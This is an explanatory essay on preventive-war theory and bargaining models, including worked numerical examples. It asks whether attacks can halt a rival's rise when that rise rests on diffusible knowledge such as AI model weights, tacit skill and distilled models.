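# Whether Preventive War Can Stop a Power Shift Driven by Knowledge That Spreads

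## Preventive war and knowledge that can be copied

Preventive war is war that a state begins in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The reasoning is that if a fight is likely to go worse in ten years than it would today, it is better to fight today. *Preventive War*, a short survey by Levy, reports that historians have found this reasoning behind decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. The reasoning depends on the attack having a lasting effect on the rival's growth. It is easy to see how an attack could do that when the growth consists of a fleet or a fortress under construction, but harder when it consists of learning, because scientists whose laboratories are bombed will still know most of what they found out in them.

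Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, notes that a country can dismantle a warhead or a centrifuge but not its engineers' knowledge, and that the strikes on Iran in June 2025 damaged nuclear sites but did little to the knowledge behind them. Artificial intelligence makes this problem harder because the finished product is itself a computer file, and a spy or a business partner can take a perfect copy.

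### Why a state fights over power its rival does not yet have

The distribution of power between two states is their relative strength, which formal models of war express as each side's probability of winning if the two fought now. If a country would probably beat its neighbour this year but would face even odds once the neighbour's new missiles arrive, the distribution of power is about to shift. The country about to lose ground is the declining state, and the neighbour is the rising state. These labels describe only relative strength. Japan in 1904 was modernising and had a capable army, but it was declining relative to Russia, whose trans-Siberian railway would soon let it move far more force into East Asia.

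A war is pre-emptive, rather than preventive, when a state believes an attack on it is imminent and wants to strike first. Bombing an airfield where enemy bombers are fuelling for a raid is pre-emptive, while bombing a half-built reactor because it might yield a bomb in five years is preventive. Levy adds that leaders who pre-empt do not want the war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders who act preventively want a war now to avoid a worse one later.

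A preventive attack can be a single air raid or a full war, and a raid can turn into a war if the target retaliates. Levy uses the term "preventive war" only for military force. He excludes covert action, arms build-ups and new alliances, even though they may serve the same aim of halting a relative decline.

Declining states usually do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb. According to Levy, the temptation to attack grows with the size of the coming shift, probably with its speed, and with the expectation that it will be permanent. It also grows if the declining state expects the rival to exploit its new position, and weakens if the declining state can find allies or rearm. A rival can also provoke an attack by crossing a military threshold,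 most clearly by acquiring nuclear weapons, even if it would remain weaker overall.

None of this yet explains why the two sides fight instead of striking a deal. War harms both sides, so some division of whatever they are quarrelling over would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which much of the later theory builds on, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from finding that division. He explained preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war for both sides fails because one side would later have reason to break it. For example, a rising state may promise to leave a disputed province alone, but the declining state can foresee that once the rising state's army has doubled, it can demand the province anyway and no court or police force will stop it.

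In Fearon's version of this argument, war can occur even when both sides know exactly how strong each is and will be, and what the other wants. The declining state fears the peace that will follow the shift, when it must accept whatever terms its stronger rival sets. That fear can lead it to war even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait, in which the United States feared what Iraq could extract if it controlled the region's oil, not that Iraq would invade America.

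Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when the commitment problem becomes bad enough to cause a war. To avoid an attack, a rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. It can hand over everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise only the share of future benefits that it would still be willing to give once it is strong. If the shift in power is small or slow, that is usually enough. If the shift is large and fast, even the largest credible offer is less than the declining state could get by fighting at once, so it fights. In this argument, war secures a share permanently; in Fearon's model, the winner gets its way in every later period.

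*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the commitment problem to AI. It considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if advanced AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. It cautiously concludes that such a promise looks very hard to make believable to adversaries who are already confident of the worst, but more useful with adversaries who are unsure, which the paper takes to be the realistic case.

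Whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: policymakers are likely to dismiss AI far beyond human ability as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The point about nuclear weapons seems stronger, because one impressive demonstration could end policymakers' disbelief but would not remove the rival's missiles.

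### Three results an attack might have

A preventive attack should be judged by comparing what the rival achieves after it with what the rival would have achieved without it. By that measure, an attack can end the rival's rise, delay it or leave it unchanged.

A preventive war ends a rival's rise if the rival never reaches the capability, either because it cannot rebuild or because it no longer wants to. The clearest example is a conquered country whose new government gives up the weapons programme. The war delays the rise if the rival reaches the capability later than it otherwise would have, as when the same engineers build a second plant three years after losing the first. It has no effect on the rise if the rival reaches the capability when it would have anyway.

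That last result can occur even if the bombs hit their targets. A programme might have to wait four years for its fuel and also need a workshop that takes one year to build. If an attacker destroys the workshop at the start, the rival rebuilds it while waiting for the fuel and loses no time. Damage is therefore a poor measure of success, and an attacker may not learn for years which of the three results it got.

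In the theory, an attack that ends a rival's rise also ends the fear that prompted it. If the attack only delays the rise, the rival approaches the same threshold again, its promises are no more believable than before, and it has a new grievance. Levy writes of limited strikes that if the adversary can rebuild "within a few years", the benefits may be too temporary to be worth the risk. Delay can still help, because a declining state can use the extra years to arm or to find allies, and both make a later shift less frightening.

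### What a technological rise consists of

The result of a preventive attack depends largely on what the rival's progress relies on. A technological rise can be divided into five ingredients, and bombing affects them very differently.

| Ingredient | Can an attacker destroy it? | Can others copy it? | Can its owner hide it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials and machines | Yes, if the attacker can find and reach them | Only by building or buying more, at close to full cost | Large plants with difficulty, small stocks more easily |
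| Trained people | Some of them; colleagues and students remain | Through years of education | Partly, by dispersing them |
| Tacit skill | Only along with the people who have it | Slowly, mostly by working side by side | Yes; there is nothing to photograph |
| Written ideas | Rarely, once several copies exist | Almost for free | Until someone publishes, leaks or steals them |
| Digital files | Only by reaching every copy | Exactly, and almost for free | Yes; a copy fits on ordinary storage |

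Preventive strikes usually target materials and machines, such as reactors, enriched uranium, centrifuges, and computer chips. These are expensive and slow to replace, and the large ones are hard to hide.

People are a more complicated target. Agahi, who leaves the moral question aside, argues that killing scientists may slow the work for a while but does not remove the system that trained them or the knowledge they have already passed on. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, suggests that this system is robust. States that succeed in building nuclear weapons almost always rely on their own scientists, and many of the first generation trained abroad before coming home to teach others. But the most expert group can be tiny. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction), reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent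 astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty people at that level. Losing several of them at once would hurt any programme, especially a young one that had not yet trained their successors.

Tacit skill is know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. Dennis traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Carrigan gives an example from Iran's centrifuge programme. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their machines tore themselves apart. Technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. They found the cause by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably some weeks.

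A programme without tacit skill is therefore slower and more expensive, and fails more often early on, but Dennis thinks the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined state. If an attack destroys a plant but the staff survive, they should be able to build a second one faster than the first, because they won't have to repeat their earlier mistakes.

Tacit skill can still fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design work stopped and no new generation of designers learned the craft, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. That would take long disuse, which an air raid does not cause. Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, a method for copying DNA, which once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by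 a machine that laboratories buy. The know-how comes with the machine, so the buyer does not need years of apprenticeship.

MacKenzie and Spinardi use "explicit knowledge" to mean anything that people can put into words or symbols and so store and pass on in a document. Such knowledge spreads easily but is seldom enough on its own. Soviet spies obtained American plans for the atomic bomb, but by Dennis's account the Soviet Union still spent four years building a nuclear industry and reinventing the practical skills that the plans left out. One piece of explicit knowledge that no attacker can take away is that an atomic bomb can be built, which the Americans had to bet on but everyone after them knew.

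Digital files are the newest ingredient, and in AI they hold much of the value. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Unlike a stolen blueprint, which the thief must still build from, stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can use without learning the skills that went into training them.

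The thief also needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Without it, the stolen weights can't be used. Training a better model takes still more compute, as well as people who know how to do it. An AI programme therefore depends both on weights, which are its easiest ingredient to copy, and on some of the heaviest industrial plant in the world. An attack would affect the two very differently.

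A state can sometimes get a model without stealing it, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt. CFG's *Beyond the binary* notes that nobody can contain such a model after its release. An attacker trying to deprive one state of the model would have to find every copy in the world.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate when companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it also works on other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and says that distillation can give a competitor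 powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) has since made a similar charge against six Chinese companies, and reports significantly shorter development times for companies that distil on this scale. If that is right, a laboratory that lost its own files could recover some of its progress by querying another developer's model.

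Diffusible knowledge is knowledge that others can easily copy or relearn and that its first holder cannot take back. The clearest examples are published model weights and printed papers. Tacit skill is mostly not diffusible, at least until someone builds it into a machine or a file.

A state's ability to hide a weapons programme matters as much as its ability to copy the knowledge behind it. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that power shifts large and rapid enough to threaten war nearly always come from a government's decision to build something, and seldom from uneven economic growth. Because building takes time, a stronger state that could see every such investment could threaten to strike before it paid off, and the rising state would not bother to start. On this view, the commitment problem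 leads to war only when the stronger state is also unsure what its rival is doing. States that hope to overturn the balance of power therefore keep their programmes secret or ambiguous, and an attacker may go to war over a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

The argument applies well to reactors and shipyards, because they are slow to build and hard to conceal, but less well to knowledge. Satellites can show that a data centre is under construction, but not whether it holds a copy of a model's weights or whether another copy left the country last month.

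## How the standard model makes war settle the contest for good

Formal models of preventive war reduce a rising state's strength to a probability of winning that is about to change, leaving out almost everything that produces that strength, such as factories, engineers and files. They treat war as a single event with one winner and a permanent result. This keeps the theory simple enough to work through by hand, but it also means that the models assume what an attack achieves.

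### Fighting now or bargaining later

Fearon built the original model, and Powell later restated it in a form that is easier to calculate with. In Powell's version, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The prize might be a territory and the period a year. In each period D proposes a division, and either side can choose war instead. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A patient state has a δ close to 1. Holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.95.

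The model treats war as a lottery that one side wins outright. If the two states fight now, R wins with probability p and D with probability 1 − p. Fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. The winner collects the remaining 1 − d in every period from then on, and the loser gets nothing. R is about to grow stronger, so its probability of winning rises to p + Δ from the next period on. Both states know all these numbers, so war cannot result from one misjudging the other.

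D's payoff from fighting at once is its chance of winning times the value of what survives:

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

If D keeps the peace, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole prize, because R has nothing more to give. From the second period on, R can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period by fighting and will not accept less. D keeps the remainder. Its payoff from peace is therefore at most

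1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

where the 1 is the first period and the rest is the discounted value of all the later ones.

This estimate puts D's payoff from peace on the high side. In Powell's version D makes the offers, so it never has to give R more than R could get by fighting. D does worse in Fearon's version, where R makes the demands. If D prefers war even on Powell's terms, changing the bargaining procedure will not make it prefer peace.

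Suppose R has a 30 per cent chance of winning now (p = 0.3), war destroys a tenth of the prize (d = 0.1) and δ is 0.95. D's payoff from war is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 20, or 12.6. Its payoff from peace depends on how much stronger R is about to become.

| | Small shift (Δ = 0.1) | Large shift (Δ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R's chance of winning from the next period | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D's payoff from war now | 12.6 | 12.6 |
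| D's best payoff from peace | 13.16 | 9.74 |
| Outcome | R can buy D off | D attacks |

With the large shift, D would need to receive 3.86 in the first period for peace to be as good as war, but R can give at most 1.

The war is still wasteful. D expects 12.6 from it and R expects 5.4, a total of 18 out of a possible 20. If they could fix a permanent split of 65 per cent for D and 35 per cent for R, D would get 13 and R would get 7, more than either expects from war. But once R has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.54 per period by fighting and will no longer settle for 0.35, so D cannot rely on the split.

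As δ approaches 1, the first period's concession becomes negligible beside everything that follows, and the comparison reduces to a simple rule. D fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what D gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, measured in the part of the prize that survives the war. The right side is what the war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, very patient states fight over any shift larger than about 0.11. The threshold rises to 0.13 at a δ of 0.95, 0.21 at 0.8, and 0.52 at 0.5. Patience often helps cooperation in other settings, but here it makes a declining state more willing to attack, because R compensates D once while D's loss is permanent.

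The result depends on how one counts the costs of war. In Fearon's original model, war imposes a fixed, one-time cost on each side instead of a lasting loss of a fraction of the prize. If c is D's cost, and R's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, D fights when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². For patient states the right side is close to zero, so very small shifts can cause very costly wars. With δ at 0.95, D would fight over a rise from 0.30 to 0.33 even if c were four times the whole yearly prize, because war would give it 10 and peace 9.93. Peace offers D little protection in this version because a stronger R, making the demands, can exploit D's wish to avoid those same costs later.

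Powell objects to fixed costs of war because they become almost negligible as states become more patient. He instead assumes that the damage is permanent. This gives more believable thresholds, but it replaces one strong assumption with another, since countries rebuild.

### How large the shift has to be

Powell also gives a more general condition, which covers any pattern of shifting power. Write B for the value of the whole prize for ever, and M(t) for what a state can secure for itself by using force at time t. War follows when

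δM_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)]

The left side is the growth in what R can secure by force between this period and the next, with next period's amount discounted to today's value. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. If this growth exceeds the surplus, no credible offer will keep D from attacking.

The formula follows from the most R can credibly offer, which is all of today's prize plus whatever R could not take by force from tomorrow on. This offer is worth 1 + δ[B − M_R(t+1)], which equals B − δM_R(t+1) because B, the value of a permanent stream of prizes, equals today's prize plus a discounted copy of the same stream. D fights if M_D(t) exceeds this amount. Subtracting M_R(t) from both sides and rearranging gives the condition.

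In the example, R can secure 5.4 by force today and, if the shift is large, 10.8 tomorrow. The discounted value of 10.8 is 10.26, and subtracting 5.4 gives 4.86 for the left side. This exceeds the surplus of 2, which is the part of the 20 that war would destroy. With the small shift, the left side is 1.44, which is less than the surplus, so a deal is possible.

The algebra does not require the two players to be states or the force to be military. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell finds the same inequality in models of coups, long civil wars and political parties that limit what their successors can do. The chapter also lets the size of the prize vary from period to period. Fighting is then more likely when the prize is small and the rising side has less to offer. Loans or foreign aid make fighting less likely because they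 allow a larger payment up front.

Powell concedes that a shift in power larger than the whole bargaining surplus is so large that it may look suspect as an account of real conflicts. A state that sees its position slipping can usually offset part of the change by spending more on arms and less on everything else. Powell suggests that power could still shift abruptly if a third party changed sides. Among 30 civil wars that Fearon and his colleague David Laitin picked at random, changes in foreign support for one side tended to accompany the end of the fighting.

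A second answer to the doubt is that the shift can happen gradually. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that last any number of periods and found that war occurs under a broader set of conditions than earlier work had shown. A relatively slow shift can cause preventive war if it persists, and the war may come only after a delay.

In a variation on the example, R's chance of winning starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 a period until it reaches 0.6. No single step is worth more than about 0.59, far below the surplus of 2, so Powell's one-period condition never holds. But even if R gave D the whole prize in all six periods of its rise, and afterwards took only what it could win by fighting, peace would be worth 12.06 to D, less than the 12.6 from attacking at the outset. The combined shift therefore gives D a reason to attack, though no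 single step would.

D delays its attack if the shift is further off. If R's chance of winning stays at 0.3 for ten periods and then jumps to 0.6, D does best to attack in the last period before the jump, because until then it can keep 0.73 of the prize in each period of peace, compared with an average of 0.63 from war. A long peace between two states is therefore weak evidence that the stronger one is not worried about a coming shift.

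German leaders in 1914 faced a gradual rise of this sort. According to Fearon, they feared that Russian military power would keep growing, which would have let Russia pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany or Austria. A Russian promise of restraint would have been pointless because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem at first to have hoped that Russia would back down, and he thinks the preventive motive mainly made them more willing to risk war.

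### What the model assumes that war fixes

D's payoff from peace includes Δ, the strength R is on course to gain in the next period, but D's payoff from war does not. An attack therefore removes that growth from the calculation, whatever was driving it.

In Powell's version, the expected shift in power no longer matters after a war because the war eliminates one of the two states, and in Fearon's because the winner's settlement lasts. Powell describes a state as using force to "lock in" a share of the benefits, and the lock-in assumption is the premise that war fixes the outcome for good. Some critics object that fighting may leave the commitment problem in place, and an attack that only delays R plainly doesn't satisfy the assumption.

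Much of D's payoff depends on this premise. With δ at 0.95, about 60 per cent of the 12.6 that D expects from war comes after the first ten periods. The formula includes those distant benefits by dividing by 1 − δ, which is correct only if a victory today still yields its full benefit decades from now.

The premise also affects the other side of the comparison. R can demand 0.54 per period after the shift because it could start a decisive war of its own. If wars settle less than the model assumes, R would gain less from victory but also lose less from defeat, so its bargaining position could be stronger or weaker. Reducing D's gains alone would therefore not correct the model.

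War might permanently settle at least three things: whether the rival survives, who holds goods such as territory, and how strong each side is relative to the other. In the model, war settles all three together, but actual wars can settle one without the others.

War's most complete result is the elimination of the rival. A state that no longer exists cannot rearm or break a promise, and the survivor gets whatever the two were fighting over. The lock-in assumption is close to literally true in this case. It reasonably describes conquest followed by annexation, or a civil war in which one faction destroys the other, but it fits an air raid badly.

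A war can also transfer a province or an oilfield while leaving both states standing. The winner collects the income for as long as it can hold the territory. If the loser's power keeps growing, it can later demand the territory back, and the winner must again choose between conceding and fighting. Fearon rules this out by assuming that the settlement lasts for every later period.

Possessing some goods adds to a state's military strength. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. A state that takes such a place improves its odds in the next war as well as its income. Fearon also observes that a rising state may escape attack by transferring some of its new strength to its rival. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, as this kind of transfer. A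 rising state could reduce its lead by sharing diffusible knowledge, but it could not give that knowledge up.

A preventive attacker usually wants to fix relative power. Destroying an army or an arsenal changes the odds at once, but whether they stay changed depends on how fast each side recovers and whether the cause of the original shift persists.

Attackers have often aimed for less than eliminating their opponent. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), an article arguing that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the logic of preventive war, lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 among the earlier cases. China's aim was mostly territorial, since it wanted to stop the United States from unifying Korea and stationing troops on the Chinese border. Israel was concerned with relative power and wanted to strike before Egypt had absorbed a large new supply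 of arms. Neither could have expected its opponent to disappear, so neither war was the kind of lottery that the model's equations describe.

### Why modellers accept it, and what depends on it

Theorists know that this picture is unrealistic. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the bargaining model describe the model as "not fully realistic". It is meant to explain why two states fail to reach a deal before fighting starts, and for that a theorist needs to know only what each side expects war to be worth. The model can therefore summarize the course of the war and the peace that follows in a single number for each side.

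Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes on a 2000 article by the political scientist Harrison Wagner, quotes a more formal defence, that decision theory allows a lottery to represent any uncertain expectations. That is true, but decision theory doesn't require the lottery to be limited to the standard model's two prizes, permanent total victory and permanent total defeat. Another prize could be "D wins, and R returns to its former strength in five years".

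Several conclusions hold without the lock-in assumption. As long as fighting is destructive, there is some arrangement that both sides would prefer to war. Powell shows this by imagining that the two states draw lots instead, with the same odds of winning but none of the destruction. This works even if the prize can't be divided. A state that will soon be stronger also remains hard to trust, because the problem comes from R's future power and not from anything that happens in a war.

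Powell's general condition also applies more widely than the worked example. M is whatever a state can secure by force, so it could be the value of an indecisive war, if calculated correctly. Without lock-in, the specific figure of (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) no longer holds. The rule that patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) exceeds d also fails, because it compares a permanent gain with permanent damage.

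The effect of patience becomes uncertain for the same reason. In the model, a patient D is eager to attack because it highly values benefits far in the future, and victory guarantees them. If victory guarantees only the near future, a patient state has less reason to fight for it. This problem is especially serious for slow shifts like those Krainin studied, because the losses D hopes to avoid lie many periods ahead and the effects of a temporary victory might end before then.

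Another of Powell's arguments depends on war eliminating the rival. States normally pay for armed forces in every period to deter an attack, and a state that eliminated its only rival could stop paying. If both states are very patient and attacking brings no special advantage, at least one of them prefers war whenever the fighting would destroy less than the two spend on deterring each other. If war would destroy a tenth of their combined resources, for example, joint military spending of more than a tenth would be enough to make one of them prefer war, even with no shift in power. President Eisenhower considered a version of this argument in 1953. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to dictatorship, and he asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. But if the loser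 survives and can rearm, the winner has to keep paying for its defences and loses much of the expected saving.

The best statistical evidence for the shifting-power mechanism comes from American state politics, where a party can lock in an advantage without force. Powell's handbook chapter cites work on this by Rui de Figueiredo. A party that controls the legislature now, but expects to lose it while keeping the governorship, has reason to give the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike out single items of spending. The veto makes the party's policies harder for the next majority to undo, and de Figueiredo found support for this pattern. Powell thinks the evidence has limited bearing on places with weak institutions, because power in a legislature swings so sharply only under the rule that a bare majority controls it. Gains from war may also be less durable than the veto, which outlasts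 the majority that created it because courts and officials keep applying it. A state that has won a war must hold on to its gains by its own strength, which is what it expected to lose.

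## What fighting must change for the commitment problem to end

If a state goes to war because it fears future weakness, that fear must ease before the state can stop fighting. The standard model doesn't explain how this happens because it treats war as the end of the game. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object to this omission in *The Armed Peace*. They start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that a war ends only when its causes are resolved. A theory of war should therefore explain how wars end as well as how they begin, and show how fighting removes the cause that the theory gives for the war.

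Explanations based on misjudgement pass this test, because two states that disagree about their relative strength can learn on the battlefield who was right, and then settle. The usual account of the commitment problem does not, because it shows how fighting removes the problem only when one side is eliminated. That seldom happens. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67, or 64 per cent, ended short of total military victory, with both sides agreeing to stop while still physically able to go on.

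The count covers wars of every kind, so we cannot tell from it how many preventive wars ended in a settlement. Preventive wars could be concentrated among the other 37. But even a few negotiated endings to preventive wars would need explaining. If the declining state, D, accepts terms while the rising state, R, is still on course to outgrow it, D can apparently tolerate the commitment problem, and it is unclear why D went to war over it.

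Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, had raised the same puzzle and reached a more radical conclusion. He argues that a preventive war should end only when neither side can expect a future gain in relative power, or when one side physically cannot continue. Even a very successful attack might not end the war, because if D's first blow cripples R's long-term development, D becomes the side with a growing advantage and R has no reason to trust D's promises. But if some settlement eventually solves the problem, two fully informed states could foresee it and agree to it before the fighting starts. Gartzke concludes that uncertainty must be the main explanation for war, and that true preventive wars are rare and intense.

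This backward reasoning assumes that the settlement that ends a war was available at the beginning, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev built a model in which it was not.

### A war of many battles

In this model, two players each hold some resources and also dispute a prize. In every period, they first bargain over how to divide everything, including their own resources, and then each decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, the game ends in peace. If at least one does, both sides lose a fixed amount in the battle, and one of them may collapse. The survivor then takes whatever is left. Agreements are not binding, so a player can accept a division and then attack with the resources it has just received.

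The shift in power comes from surprise. When both sides fight, either may collapse, but when one attacks an opponent that has chosen not to fight, only the opponent risks collapse in that battle. Peace therefore requires a division that leaves neither side willing to attack while the other holds back.

In the worked example, each player starts with 30 and the prize is worth 12, for a total of 72. In each battle, both sides lose 1 and there is an 18 per cent chance of a collapse. The table compares an equal share of everything with what a player could expect from accepting that share and then launching a surprise attack.

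| Period | Total left | Equal share | Expected value of a surprise attack | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 36 | 37.26 | Battle |
| 6 | 62 | 31 | 32.23 | Battle |
| 12 | 50 | 25 | 28.32 | Battle |
| 13 | 48 | 24 | 23.97 | Peace |
| 14 | 46 | 23 | 23.09 | Battle |
| 20 | 34 | 17 | 16.84 | Peace |

If neither player collapses first, they fight twelve battles and settle in period 13. Periods 12 and 13 differ in what follows a failed surprise attack. In period 12, both players know they will make peace in the next period whatever happens. To get an 18 per cent chance of taking everything, an attacker therefore risks only one battle, which would do little damage. In period 13, a failed attack would start a new round of fighting that could not end until period 20, which is just bad enough to deter both sides.

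A threat to fight to the finish would deter attack more strongly and make peace possible from period 6, but not before. Neither side believes such a threat, though, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. The prospect of an early peace therefore makes an attack more attractive and prolongs the war, until the fighting has destroyed so much that too little is left to win.

This answers Gartzke's backward argument. The players cannot adopt the terms of period 13 in period 1, because with 72 still at stake a surprise attack is worth more than an equal share. The war also leaves both worse off than if they had surrendered the prize. They destroy 24 between them in a dispute over 12. With an equal split, each ends up with 24, but it would have kept 30 by conceding at the start. They keep fighting because they cannot recover past losses, so only the next battle's prospects matter.

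The example shows that a negotiated end is possible, but not that it is likely. With an 18 per cent chance of collapse in each battle, the players have only about a 9 per cent chance of getting through all twelve battles without one. In the other 91 per cent of cases, the war ends by eliminating a player, as in the standard model. Leventoğlu and Slantchev chose the numbers for illustration, so these odds are no reason to reject their mechanism. But the example does not reproduce the historical pattern that motivated it.

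A more serious limit is that neither state in the model is rising. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in a draft of *The Armed Peace*, introduced the puzzle with a declining state facing a growing rival, but that version of the model also relied on surprise attack. They expect their results to carry over to power shifts because, as Powell showed, a first-strike advantage and a rival's growth cause war through the same mechanism. But it does not follow that the same kind of destruction would end both problems.

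Exhaustion brings peace in their model because each battle destroys a fixed amount, so fighting becomes less worthwhile as the total shrinks. The first battle destroys 2 out of 72, or about 3 per cent, and a battle in period 13 would destroy 2 out of 48, or about 4 per cent. If every battle instead destroyed the same percentage of what was left, each period would be a smaller copy of the one before, and there would be no reason for fighting to bring peace closer. Shrinking the prize would not bring peace closer under the standard model's rule for patient states either, because that rule does not depend on the prize's size. A war that destroyed a third of everything would leave D's reason to fight unchanged if R's chance of winning was still about to double.

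Exhaustion could still end a war over knowledge, because it makes victory less valuable and does not require anyone to lose that knowledge. But it is extremely destructive, and a state that planned a short strike on a rival's laboratories would not have chosen it.

### Slowing the rise, and learning about it

*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) comes closer to the problem of a growing rival. It models factions competing as one of them consolidates control of a state. They fight while power is shifting rapidly, make deals when it shifts slowly or is stable, and fight again if rapid shifts return. Fighting therefore has to slow the shift enough for the two sides to bargain, but it doesn't have to stop the shift altogether or eliminate anyone.

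The cause of a war may need to be absent only when the parties settle, not permanently. In the standard model, a declining state (D) that faces a large shift ten periods away prefers to wait. An attack that delayed an imminent shift by ten periods would put D in that position, so it would be consistent for D to stop fighting even though it expected the same problem to return.

If knowledge survives an attack, the commitment problem can return in a worse form. Suppose that R's chance of winning was rising from 0.3 to 0.6 over six periods when an attack sent it back to 0.3. R's engineers remember their work, so the second rise to 0.6 takes only two periods. With the figures used earlier for the standard model, no single period of the slow rise added more than about 0.59 to what R could secure by force, well below the bargaining surplus of 2. The first period of the fast rise adds about 2.3,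 which exceeds that surplus. R could have conceded enough to keep D from attacking for a while during the slow rise, but it can't do so for even one period during the fast one. An attack helps to end the commitment problem in Powell's sense only if R rebuilds slowly, and surviving knowledge lets R rebuild faster.

D will usually be unsure how quickly R can recover. In models where uncertainty alone causes war, fighting reveals what the two sides didn't know, which helps to end the war. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combined uncertainty with shifting power and found that learning can instead make a war harder to end. A state's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, and a war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts.

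This could easily happen in a war over a research programme. An attacker might set out to destroy one plant, then learn from captured records that the rival had trained several hundred engineers and stored copies of its designs elsewhere. Destroying the plant would then seem inadequate, and the attacker might demand control over the engineers or a new government. Alternatively, it might discover that the programme had barely started, which would make a settlement easier. The model implies that an attacker can't count on better information to keep its aims limited, though not that wars over knowledge must escalate.

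### Occupation, disarmament and a new government

Eliminating the rising state remains the simplest solution. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, argues that a strong state may attack a weaker one to crush it and avoid making concessions later. This would work against a rise based on knowledge, because the eliminated state's scientists would no longer have a government that could use their work against D. But they might take that work to another country and strengthen a different rival.

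Occupation leaves the rival in existence but puts its territory under the victor's control. The occupier can close laboratories, choose which projects get money, and take over the power stations and data centres without which the scientists' knowledge is of little military use. These measures work without erasing what the scientists know, but only while the troops remain and only inside the territory they hold. The occupier cannot reach copies of files abroad or people who left before the troops arrived.

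A victor can also impose disarmament by treaty and withdraw. This suits weapons that inspectors can count, such as ships and aircraft, but does little about the ability to build them again. After the First World War, Germany faced strict limits on its forces but kept most of its industry and technical skill, and it was openly rearming by the mid-1930s. The loser's promise not to rearm has the same weakness as any promise by a rising state, so the settlement depends on whether the victor will still be willing to use force years later. The knowledge the loser keeps shortens the time the victor has to notice a violation and act.

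A change of government instead aims to alter what the rival wants to do with its power. If it succeeds, the knowledge that survives is no longer a threat. The evidence on whether it succeeds is mixed. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examines every period of peace that followed a cease-fire in an interstate war from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when a foreign power had imposed a new regime at the end of the war. The effect faded over time if the new regime was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the cease-fire agreement made almost no difference, as one would expect if written promises do little to solve commitment problems.

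A victor can usually impose a government only after winning decisively, so the loser's weakness may explain some of the longer peace. Lo and colleagues tested for postwar changes in the balance of power, among other factors, which partly addresses this concern.

*You Can't Always Get What You Want*, an article in *International Security*, finds that foreign-imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improves them. The article draws on a new dataset and a study of the Congo Wars.

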